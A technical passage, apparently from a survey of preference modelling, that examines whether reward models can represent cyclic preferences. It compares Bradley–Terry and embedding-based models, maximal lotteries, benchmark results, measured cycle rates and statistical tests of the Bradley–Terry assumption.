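The most direct way to test whether a preference model can learn cycles is to train it on cyclic data. Zhang and colleagues built such data from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several responses to each prompt are rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses in which A is rated above B on one criterion, B above C on another, and C above A on a third, and recorded the three comparisons as ordinary preferences. They made four datasets of 216 to 363 items each, leaving out a different criterion each time.

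They trained a Bradley–Terry model and the General Preference Model on each dataset. Both started from Gemma-2B-it, a language model with two billion parameters, and both went through the data 50 times. The percentages show how often each model picked the preferred response:

| Criteria in the loop | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
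| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

A model with one score per response puts the three responses in an order, and no order matches all three verdicts in a loop. Three of the six possible orders match two verdicts, and the other three match only one. On complete three-way loops, a score-based model's accuracy therefore cannot exceed 66.7%, and random scores average 50%. If the test covered every loop completely, Bradley–Terry's 62.4% means that its scores gave one of the better orders in about 87% of loops, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as behaving like a random guess. The maximum-likelihood fit gives all three responses equal scores, so the accuracy depends on whatever small differences remain after training.

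The embedding model's perfect result is also limited, because Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the training dataset, although with different pairs from those used in training. Every set of three responses is a cycle by construction, so any two verdicts determine the third. The result shows that the model can store cycles among responses it has already processed, but not that it can predict cycles among new ones.

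These datasets can't be used to estimate how common cycles are, because Zhang and colleagues kept only the sets of responses that formed a cycle. The cycles also depend on changing the criterion from pair to pair. A judge who used honesty throughout would rank the three responses consistently. If different judges each applied one criterion to every pair, the preference matrix would average over the criteria, and the cycle might disappear. For instance, A could beat B on honesty but lose to B on the other three criteria.

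*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a fourth response that is rated higher than the other three on every selected criterion. Each prompt then has six pairs, three that involve the dominant response and three that form the loop. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the level a model reaches by getting the dominant response's three wins right and guessing on the loop. It then rose towards 100% as the models learned the loop. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds a score to the embedding, reached the 75% level sooner than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and ended with higher accuracy. The paper describes this pattern but gives no table of final accuracies, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

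A General Preference Model with two coordinates did not learn the loop, as expected from the geometry of arrows in a plane. Neither this model nor Bradley–Terry can get more than five of the six pairs (83%) right. But the dominant response is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery selects it with probability 1 once a model gets its three wins right, and the second stage of learning, from 75% to 100%, does not change the lottery.

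### Tests on ordinary preferences

Researchers had already compared the two kinds of model on ordinary data. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a pairwise model that takes both responses as input. They used the same base language models and the same comparisons for both, then tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one:

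| Section of RewardBench | Bradley–Terry, 2B | Pairwise, 2B | Bradley–Terry, 8B | Pairwise, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Chat, hard cases | 40.8% | 40.5% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| Safety | 81.2% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning | 74.2% | 80.7% | 87.8% | 94.8% |

The labels 2B and 8B give the sizes of the base models in billions of parameters. The pairwise model scored 6.5 and 7 points higher than Bradley–Terry in reasoning and was within two points of it elsewhere. Ye and colleagues note that the training data included little mathematics or code, so the gain may reflect better generalization. They also chose the training settings mainly for Bradley–Terry, so more tuning might help the pairwise model.

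Each RewardBench item involves a verdict on only one pair, so a model with one score per response could in principle get every item right without representing cycles. The pairwise model may do better at reasoning simply because errors in a solution are easier to find when there is another solution to compare it with.

The General Preference Model processes each response separately, so this explanation does not apply to its results. Zhang and colleagues trained it and a Bradley–Terry model on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection. On RewardBench, the General Preference Model averaged 82.29 with the 2B base model, compared with 74.85 for Bradley–Terry, and 91.90 with the 8B model, compared with 90.56. Its scores are the best from four embedding sizes, selected by their results on RewardBench itself.

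*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* retrained both models on the same collection and found a much smaller difference for the 2B model. With two-coordinate embeddings, the averages are:

| Base model and study | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 80.33 | 5.48 |
| 2B, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
| 8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.37 | 0.81 |
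| 8B, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

The embedding model's 2B result barely changed, while the Bradley–Terry result rose by almost five points. Most of the original 2B gain therefore came from a weak baseline. The remaining gains are no larger than the effects of other design choices. Zhang and colleagues tried 16 versions of the 8B embedding model, with different numbers of coordinates and with or without the prompt weights and the scaling to length 1. The average scores of these versions ranged from 90.18 to 91.90, and three scored below the Bradley–Terry model.

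On RewardBench 2, a harder successor with four candidate responses per prompt, the embedding model had almost no advantage. Bradley–Terry averaged 55.93 with the 2B base model and 70.10 with the 8B one, while the better of two embedding sizes reached 56.40 and 70.08. The hybrid model scored 57.63 and 70.95, 1.23 and 0.85 points above the best alternative. Removing the hybrid's prompt weights lowered the score by up to 1.14 points in some versions and raised it in another, so the hybrid's lead is also about as large as the effect of an ordinary design change.

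*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasizes the benchmark's Ties section, which tests whether a model treats several correct answers alike while still preferring them to wrong ones. The hybrid scored 39.22% with the 2B base model and 74.51% with the 8B one, compared with 38.24% and 73.53% for the best alternatives. These percentages are all multiples of 1/102, so the lead is one prompt in each case. Bradley–Terry can also represent ties exactly by giving the tied answers equal scores.

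### Policies trained on each kind of model

Better preference predictions matter in alignment only if they lead to a better policy. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two methods, their own General Preference Optimization (GPO) and Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO). In each round of SPPO, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, the preference model estimates how often each one beats the others, and training shifts the policy towards the responses that win more often. GPO does the same but uses log-odds instead of win probabilities.

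They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-turbo. The benchmark reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which corrects for the judge's tendency to favor longer answers. After the third round, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, replacing Bradley–Terry with the General Preference Model had these effects:

| Method and size of preference model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
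|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2B | 42.1% → 45.6% | 40.0% → 36.1% | +17% |
| GPO, 2B | 44.2% → 48.3% | 42.2% → 37.7% | +20% |
| SPPO, 8B | 40.9% → 41.6% | 42.6% → 39.5% | +22% |
| GPO, 8B | 38.6% → 41.5% | 40.4% → 39.0% | +65% |

Over all three rounds, the raw win rate rose in all 12 comparisons and the length-controlled rate fell in ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may better capture the value of answers that address several aspects of a prompt. The results are equally consistent with a preference model that overrates length and a judge that has the same bias. When Zhang and colleagues normalized the GPO updates by answer length, using the 2B preference models, the length-controlled rates after one round were 45.55% for the embedding model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

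Policies trained with the embedding model had no consistent advantage on MT-Bench either, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations. They had the higher average grade in four of the 12 comparisons, all with the 2B preference model. The largest difference, in the third GPO round with the 8B preference model, favored Bradley–Terry. The policy trained with the embedding model averaged 7.54, compared with 8.26 for Bradley–Terry and 8.03 before any preference training.

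*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compared the hybrid with both earlier models under SPPO, and then combined it with Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization, which begins with the ranking and phases in the cyclic term. The results after three rounds on AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) and on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult prompts, are:

| Preference model and training method | AlpacaEval, 2B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Arena-Hard, 2B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
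|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model, SPPO | 40.3% | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.2% |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.0% | 40.6% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, dynamic method | 44.8% | 41.9% | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The hybrid has a clear lead when the preference model is small, but with the 8B preference model and the same training method, its AlpacaEval result is within 0.1 points of Bradley–Terry's. In another test, with a 9B Gemma model as the policy, the hybrid with the dynamic method reached 52.2%, compared with 48.8% for Bradley–Terry with SPPO. That comparison changes both the preference model and the training method, so it cannot separate their effects.

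GPT models judged all these answers. One human annotator compared 500 pairs and agreed with the AlpacaEval judge on 442 of them, or 88%. Three different GPT judges ranked three of the trained policies in the same order. These results make it less likely that the choice of judge explains the ranking, but differences of about a point could still be noise.

The tests of the dynamic schedule are more informative about cycles than the main comparison. With the 8B preference model, the length-controlled win rate was 40.6% when the ranking and the cyclic term had equal, constant weight. It was 41.9% when training started with only the ranking and 38.7% when it started with only the cyclic term. The policy improved most when training relied mainly on the ranking, which Bradley–Terry can already represent, although the cyclic term also captures some of the ranking.

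Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) report the largest advantage for embeddings, in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*. They start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt and training favors those that score above the group's average. They replace the single reward with embeddings that have three planes. In each plane, a response's score is its average result against the rest of the group. They rescale these scores so that every plane has the same spread, then add them up using the model's prompt weights. A separate controller reduces the weight of any plane that begins to account for an unusually large share of the variation, and strengthens the penalty for drifting from the original model.

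With 8B preference models, this method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with Bradley–Terry rewards. Its answers were about 15% shorter, so length does not explain the gain. With 2B preference models, the rates were 51.1% and 39.9%. The method also scored higher on MT-Bench, 8.33 to 7.69. The comparison uses the third pass through the training prompts, by which time GRPO with Bradley–Terry had declined from an earlier peak.

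Umer and colleagues' ablations suggest that cycles account for little of this 14.6-point difference. A single plane can express a cycle, but using one plane instead of three gave a win rate of 44.2%, only 2.3 points above GRPO with Bradley–Terry. Scaling all the planes together instead of separately lowered the win rate by about four points, and switching off the controller lowered it by 3.7. Cycles may still contribute, because three planes can represent more complicated cyclic preferences than one. But three separate ordinary rewards, rescaled in the same way, might also prevent the policy from exploiting a single quality such as length, and none of the five baselines tests this.

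The separate rescaling also changes what the policy learns to optimize, because the combined score no longer equals the log-odds that the preference model predicts. A policy that does well under this method therefore does not approximate the maximal lottery of the fitted matrix, regardless of its win rate on AlpacaEval.

### Predicting the next comparison

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight real datasets, seven from games and sports and one from Chatbot Arena. They randomly split each dataset in half and estimated ratings from the first half. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the second half twice, once in the usual form and once with the two competitors' first-half ratings as extra inputs for each game. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the extra inputs can improve the fit only by chance.

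The tests rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight datasets, with a p-value of about 0.001 for Chatbot Arena and below 0.0001 for the rest. For Chatbot Arena and the card game Hearthstone, the test did not reject the model with the first choice of extra inputs, but did with a different choice. A rejection does not imply a cycle, since preferences that follow a consistent order but not the logistic formula would also fail the test, as would skills that change over time. In a large dataset, such as Chatbot Arena's almost 1.5 million comparisons of 129 language models, even a small departure from Bradley–Terry can produce a very low p-value.

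Tang and colleagues then asked which rating systems best predicted each result before it happened. Elo, Glicko and TrueSkill all give each competitor one main rating. The alternatives were vector ratings that allow cycles, as in multidimensional Elo, and a table that stores a separate win rate for every pair. Performance is the average logistic loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693:

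| Dataset | Games per competitor | Elo | Best of the three single-rating systems | Vector ratings | Separate rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renju | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | not reported |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6730 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5689 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
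| Go | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | not reported |
| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6602 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6893 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

A single-rating system had the lowest loss on seven of the eight datasets, even though the model behind Elo was wrong on all of them. Vector ratings beat plain Elo on chess and Go, but other single-rating systems beat both.

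Tang and colleagues explain this by splitting a system's total loss into two parts. The first is the loss the system would have had if it had used the best ratings it allows from the start. This part is lower for flexible systems because they can fit more patterns. The second, called regret, is the extra loss while the system is learning its ratings. Each Elo update is a small step that reduces the loss on the latest game. Since that loss is convex in the ratings, a standard theorem limits Elo's average regret to a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of competitors and T the number of games. The guarantee holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong or skills change. The loss for vector ratings is not convex, so the theorem does not cover them.

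When data are sparse, regret makes up most of the difference between systems, which favors Elo. The StarCraft dataset has about 22,000 players and 427,000 games, but 243 million possible pairs. Almost none of these pairs ever played each other, so a separate win rate for each pair is of little use. In simulations with 1,000 players and 100,000 games, Elo predicted better than the flexible systems. With 100 players and the same number of games, the flexible systems could do better, because they had enough data to benefit from their closer fit.

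The simulated players followed a consistent order, so there were no cycles to represent. The flexible systems still had an advantage because they could fit win probabilities that score differences cannot reproduce. Better predictions than Bradley–Terry on dense data, from a model that can represent cycles, are therefore not evidence that the data contain cycles.

Sparse data cannot explain the Chatbot Arena result. Chatbot Arena has an average of about 181 comparisons for each possible pair of models, and Hearthstone, with 27 types of deck, has about 178 per pair. Yet vector ratings did better than Elo on Hearthstone and slightly worse on Chatbot Arena. The most likely reason is that Hearthstone results depend more on the particular pairing. The effect is small in absolute terms even on Hearthstone, where vector ratings improved on a coin flip by 0.0084 and Elo by 0.0033. Chatbot Arena also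 pools votes from many prompts, so Elo can fit the overall results well even if there are cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

The account applies only loosely to reward modeling. The data there are far sparser than in any of these datasets, but reward networks and embedding networks can both learn about a response from comparisons of other responses.

### From accuracy to the lottery

Accuracy and prediction loss are averages over pairs, while a maximal lottery can depend on only a few pairs. Suppose the majorities rank ten responses in a consistent order. If a model gets 44 of the 45 majorities right but reverses the one between the first and second responses, its lottery selects the second response with certainty. Another model could get only the first response's nine wins right and reverse the other 36 majorities, and its lottery would still correctly select the first response,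 despite an accuracy of 20%.

Models are more likely to reverse close majorities, which limits the harm. If 51% of annotators prefer the first response to the second, returning the second gives an exploitability of only 0.01. Tang and colleagues also found in their simulations that systems with a lower prediction loss tended to reverse fewer majorities. Better prediction therefore usually helps, but the improvement may be on pairs that don't affect the lottery.

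When the top responses form a cycle, a model can predict every winner correctly and still produce the wrong lottery, because the lottery depends on the sizes of the majorities. In the worked example, the majorities are 60%, 90% and 60%. A model that predicts 70% for all three gets the winners right but gives each response a probability of one third. That lottery is as exploitable as choosing B alone, as the Bradley–Terry fit does. Zhang and colleagues' tests on built-in cycles cannot detect this error because the labels record only which response won.

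A win rate against a fixed opponent can favor the wrong policy. If the opponent in the worked example always answers C, a policy that always answers B wins 90% of the time, while the true maximal lottery wins 50%. If the opponent always answers A, the lottery still wins 50%, but B wins only 40%. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare every policy with one reference model, so their scores measure how well a policy does against that model rather than how hard the policy is to beat. Both also use a language model as the judge, and its preference matrix may differ from the annotators'.

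Measuring exploitability requires the best opponent's true win rate, so the preference matrix must be known or estimated with many annotators per pair. In their experiment with colors, Maura-Rivero and colleagues could check a trained policy against the correct lottery because they had invented the population. Researchers could compare preference models in the same way. They would fit Bradley–Terry and a model that can represent cycles to the same sample from a known matrix, compute an equilibrium from each, and find how often the best opponent beats each equilibrium under the original matrix.

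## How much cyclic structure real preference data contain, and how to test for it

If people's preferences among responses rarely form cycles, a model that cannot represent cycles loses little. Some theorems predict that cycles are almost certain once there are enough responses, but these theorems depend on strong assumptions about how annotators rank the responses.

### Cycles among random rankings

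Liu and colleagues proved that rewards can preserve every majority only if there is no preference cycle, and they also calculated how likely a cycle is. They assume at least three annotators, each of whom ranks all n responses consistently. If every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. Cycles are much less common with only three responses. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had a cycle.

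A similar theorem holds for the Luce model, in which responses can differ in quality. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses by picking a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then picking each later choice in the same way from those that remain. The theorem requires all the weights to stay between two fixed positive numbers, however many responses there are. Under the same condition, the probability that the panel has a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of responses grows. With three annotators, this probability shrinks roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so quadrupling n roughly halves it.

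These cycles come from the small size of the panel, since the theorem describes the votes of a few people on a great many responses. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks y above y′ with probability λ(y)/(λ(y) + λ(y′)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the score. A Bradley–Terry model would therefore represent the underlying population perfectly, and that population has no cycles. If developers keep the responses fixed and add annotators, the majorities converge to the order of the weights λ, unless some weights are equal.

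The limits on the weights are also unrealistic for many sets of responses, because they guarantee the worst response some minimum chance of beating the best one, even when the worst is off-topic or in the wrong language. Suppose each response has four times the weight of the next, so 80% of annotators prefer the best response to the second best. With a panel of three annotators, the best response is then the Condorcet winner at least 88% of the time, however long the list is. Cycles still appear lower in the list. Any three neighboring responses form one about 0.3% of the time, so a list of 3,000 responses contains at least one cycle more than 95% of the time.

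The assumption is more plausible when the responses are many rewordings of one good answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues think it unlikely that any single text would beat every other possible text, and near-identical wordings are one reason to agree. But if people barely care which wording they get, the majority margins are tiny, and a policy that always returns one good wording has almost no exploitability.

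### Which cycles change the lottery

A cycle changes the maximal lottery only if it involves the best responses. For instance, the cycle of A, B and C made no difference once a majority preferred D to each of them. If there are no ties, the lottery puts all its weight on the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Some members may get no weight. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a loop with two-thirds majorities, and the lottery gives one third to each of three responses and nothing to the fourth.

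Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that the Smith set could serve as a core of high-quality answers when there is no Condorcet winner. This works only if the set excludes some responses. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, prove that for a fixed odd number of annotators with uniformly random rankings, the probability that the Smith set contains every response approaches one as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks like n^(−1/2), while the probability of a Smith set with exactly three members shrinks faster, like n^(−3/2). Real lists, however, contain responses that nearly everyone rejects, and these would usually fall outside the set.

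A useful study of real preferences would report how many prompts have any cycle and how many have no Condorcet winner. To find the first rate when there are no ties, it only needs to check for cycles of three, because Liu and colleagues show that every longer cycle implies one. The second rate determines how often the lottery has to mix.

### Loops in the verdicts of language models

Most published cycle rates come from language models used as judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, tested several judges for cycles of three verdicts. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) did a similar test with Llama 3 models, using the public datasets UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

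| Judge | Study | Loop rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | *LFQA-HP-1M* | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, overall quality | *Pairwise or Pointwise* | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, instruction following | *Pairwise or Pointwise* | 8.5% |

These rates depend on what the researchers count. *Pairwise or Pointwise* counts cases where the judge prefers A to B and B to C (a chain) but does not prefer A to C. *LFQA-HP-1M* treats a set of three responses as untestable if one response wins both of the first two comparisons, since the third verdict cannot complete a cycle. A judge that flips a coin for every pair produces cycles in 25% of all sets of three, but in 50% of those where the first two verdicts form a chain. A cycle rate of 10.8% among chains would correspond to 3.9% of all sets.

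Even a correctly counted loop rate is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, because random noise also produces loops. A judge that draws each verdict from a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 produces loops in 12.7% of sets. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, the rate is 2.8%. Most of the rates in the table fall in this range, so they could come from judges with a consistent but noisy order. To distinguish cyclic preferences from noise, researchers would have to ask the judge about each pair many times, in both orders, and check whether the majority verdicts form a loop.

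*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 language models. On choices based on Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51), but noise could also explain these results. Models with a strong position bias were more likely to have cycles. Excluding six of them weakened the correlation between capability and cycles to −0.60, and the corresponding rank correlation, −0.43, was no longer statistically significant.

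Some cycles may arise because a language model applies different standards on different occasions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several consistent orders. Combining choices from these orders can produce a cycle, as can combining the choices of different annotators. The paper's statistical model recovers the separate orders from the combined data.

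No one seems to have published a rate for cycles in human comparisons of model outputs. Collecting the data would be expensive because several annotators would have to judge every pair in a set of three outputs. For other kinds of choice, Singh and Davidov cite reports of cyclic preferences going back to Tversky's work in 1969, but also later papers that dispute how common they are.

### Votes on whole models

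Public leaderboards have many votes on each pair, but the votes compare language models across prompts rather than answers to one prompt. Khalaf and colleagues computed maximal lotteries for 23 models on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) from about 37,000 votes cast in 2025. The lottery for the pooled votes put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Any cycles among the other models therefore did not affect the result, and a Bradley–Terry ranking with Gemini 2.5 Pro on top would have led to the same lottery.

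They then divided the votes by prompt language and looked for the lottery with the best worst-case win rate across English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. This robust lottery mixed Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Such a mixture hedges against differences between groups, and it can be necessary even if every group has a consistent order.

Khalaf and colleagues measured these differences by the probability that two randomly chosen groups have opposite majorities on a pair of models. For the five most disputed pairs, this probability was between 42% and 47%. The reported figures match the formula 2s(1 − s), where s is the share of the pair's votes that come from groups favoring one of the two models. The measure therefore cannot exceed 50%, and it ignores the size of each group's majority.

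Small samples make the disagreement hard to interpret. The most disputed pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, received 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. If two models were equally popular in every language, English would still disagree with all three other languages one time in eight by chance. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so some should show this pattern even without real differences between languages.

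A lottery can also overfit the votes used to compute it. Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from 80% of the LMArena votes and tested them on the remaining 20%. The ordinary maximal lottery's win rate fell by about six percentage points on the new votes, while the most robust version's fell by about two.

### Measuring the strength of a cycle

The cyclic part's share, about 58% in the worked example, measures how cyclic the log-odds are relative to their overall size. In *The Network HHD*, Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020) instead measure the cyclic part's absolute size. Their Hodge measure is the square root of the sum of the cyclic part's squared entries, with one entry for each pair.

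Older measures use only the direction of each majority. Kendall's counts the cyclic sets of three, and Slater's counts the fewest majorities that must change sides to leave a consistent order. Both give a value of 1 to a loop of three 99% majorities and to a loop of three 51% majorities, although the Hodge measure is over a hundred times higher for the stronger loop:

| Preferences among A, B and C | Cyclic triples | Hodge measure | Cyclic share | Exploitability of the best single response |
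|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop of three 99% majorities | 1 | 7.96 | 100% | 0.49 |
| Loop of three 51% majorities | 1 | 0.07 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Worked example | 1 | 1.74 | 58% | 0.10 |
| A over B 99%, B over C 99%, A over C 51% | 0 | 5.28 | 66% | 0 |

Strang and colleagues use the preferences in the last row as an example of a consistent order that does not fit Bradley–Terry. A is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery selects A with certainty. The Hodge measure and the cyclic share are still both higher than in the worked example, so a large cyclic part does not prove that the preferences contain a cycle.

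Sampling noise also makes preferences look cyclic. If n responses are equally good and the estimated log-odds contain only noise, the expected cyclic share is (n − 2)/n, the number of independent loops divided by the number of pairs. For ten responses, that is 36/45, or 80%. Researchers should compare the observed share with the shares in data simulated under the fitted Bradley–Terry model, using the same number of comparisons per pair. Strang and colleagues show that filling in missing pairs at random also makes preferences look more cyclic than they are.

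### Testing the Bradley–Terry assumption

*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) develops a test of whether score differences can explain the data. The idea can be illustrated with a marker that moves between responses. At each step, an annotator compares the marker's current response with a randomly drawn opponent, and the marker moves to the opponent if it wins. Over time, the marker spends more of its steps on stronger responses. Makur and Singh prove that preferences are Bradley–Terry exactly when the marker moves equally often in both directions between every pair, provided that the order of presentation makes no difference.

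In the worked example, the marker spends about 35% of its time on A, 45% on B and 20% on C. It moves from A to C at a rate of 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, but from C to A at only 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.08. The difference, about 0.13, is the same on the other two pairs, so the net flow runs steadily from A to C to B and back to A. The test statistic sums estimates of the squared imbalance on each pair. It can use only pairs with at least two comparisons, because a single verdict is not enough to distinguish an imbalance from noise. The test therefore cannot be used on preference datasets with one label per pair.

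"Minimax" means that Makur and Singh judge a test by its worst case. They look for the smallest distance from Bradley–Terry at which some test can keep the worst-case probabilities of a false alarm and a miss to a total of at most one half. The distance is roughly the root-mean-square difference between the true probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry matrix. If annotators compare each of n responses with every other k times, the smallest detectable distance is proportional to 1/√(nk), so quadrupling either n or k halves it. In practice, Makur and Singh set the cutoff with a permutation method, which reshuffles the data to estimate how large the test statistic would be by chance.

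*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to models that apply another known curve, such as the normal curve, to score differences. The smallest detectable distance shrinks at the same rate when annotators compare all pairs. Developers can also repeat the newer test as comparisons arrive without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm.

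As with Tang and colleagues' test on Chatbot Arena, a rejection does not imply a cycle. With enough data, the test will reject Bradley–Terry for the consistent order in the last row of the table. Position bias alone can also cause a rejection, because the 2024 test treats "A shown before B" and "B shown before A" as separate comparisons and counts any disagreement between them as evidence against Bradley–Terry. Failing to reject does not prove that Bradley–Terry holds either, since the test covers only the pairs that annotators compared and may miss small departures.

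To confirm a particular cycle, researchers can test each of its majorities separately and accept the cycle only if all of them are significantly above 50%. In the worked example, with 150 comparisons per pair and a 5% significance level, each 60% majority passes about 77% of the time, so the whole cycle passes about 60% of the time. This test takes 450 comparisons for three responses. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so researchers who search many of these sets for a cycle need a stricter significance level.

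### A procedure for choosing a model class

Developers who want to know whether Bradley–Terry is good enough for a maximal lottery can compare it directly with a model that allows cycles:

1. Draw several responses to each of a sample of prompts from the policy that training will start from. Have annotators compare every pair repeatedly, in random order, and set aside all the verdicts of about a fifth of the annotators.
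2. Fit both models to the remaining verdicts and compare their average logistic loss on the verdicts set aside.
3. Compute a maximal lottery from each fitted matrix.
4. Estimate the exploitability of each lottery on the verdicts set aside. Use half of them to choose the strongest opponent and the other half to measure its win rate, since an opponent chosen and measured on the same votes will look too strong.
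5. Resample the annotators used for fitting, refit both models and recompute both lotteries, perhaps 200 times. Repeat the exercise with different weights on the pairs, because resampling alone does not show how far the result depends on the comparison distribution.
6. For each prompt, report which responses get different probabilities from the two lotteries, how often the difference recurs across the resamples, and which lottery is less exploitable.

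Step 2 alone can favor Bradley–Terry even when there is a real cycle. In a loop of three 55% majorities, the best Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for every pair, which raises the average loss by about 0.005. A model that fits each pair separately avoids this extra loss but has one more parameter to estimate, so it predicts new verdicts better on average only when there are more than about 100 comparisons in total. Using Bradley–Terry with fewer comparisons does limited harm, because any single response has an exploitability of only 0.05.

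The lotteries are still necessary even when one model clearly predicts better, because a model that fits the data more closely can produce a worse lottery, as the two-coordinate embedding of A, B, C and D did.

If the two lotteries agree on nearly every prompt, developers can keep the simpler model. In the worked example, they would disagree consistently. With 100 comparisons per pair, the observed majorities form the true cycle in about 95% of samples, while Bradley–Terry ranks B first in more than 99%. If each majority in the cycle were only 51%, the same number of comparisons would reproduce the cycle in only about 16% of samples, so the flexible model's lottery would change from one resample to the next. More comparisons among the leading responses would help settle such a case, but they may not be worth paying for when the best single response has an exploitability of only 0.01.
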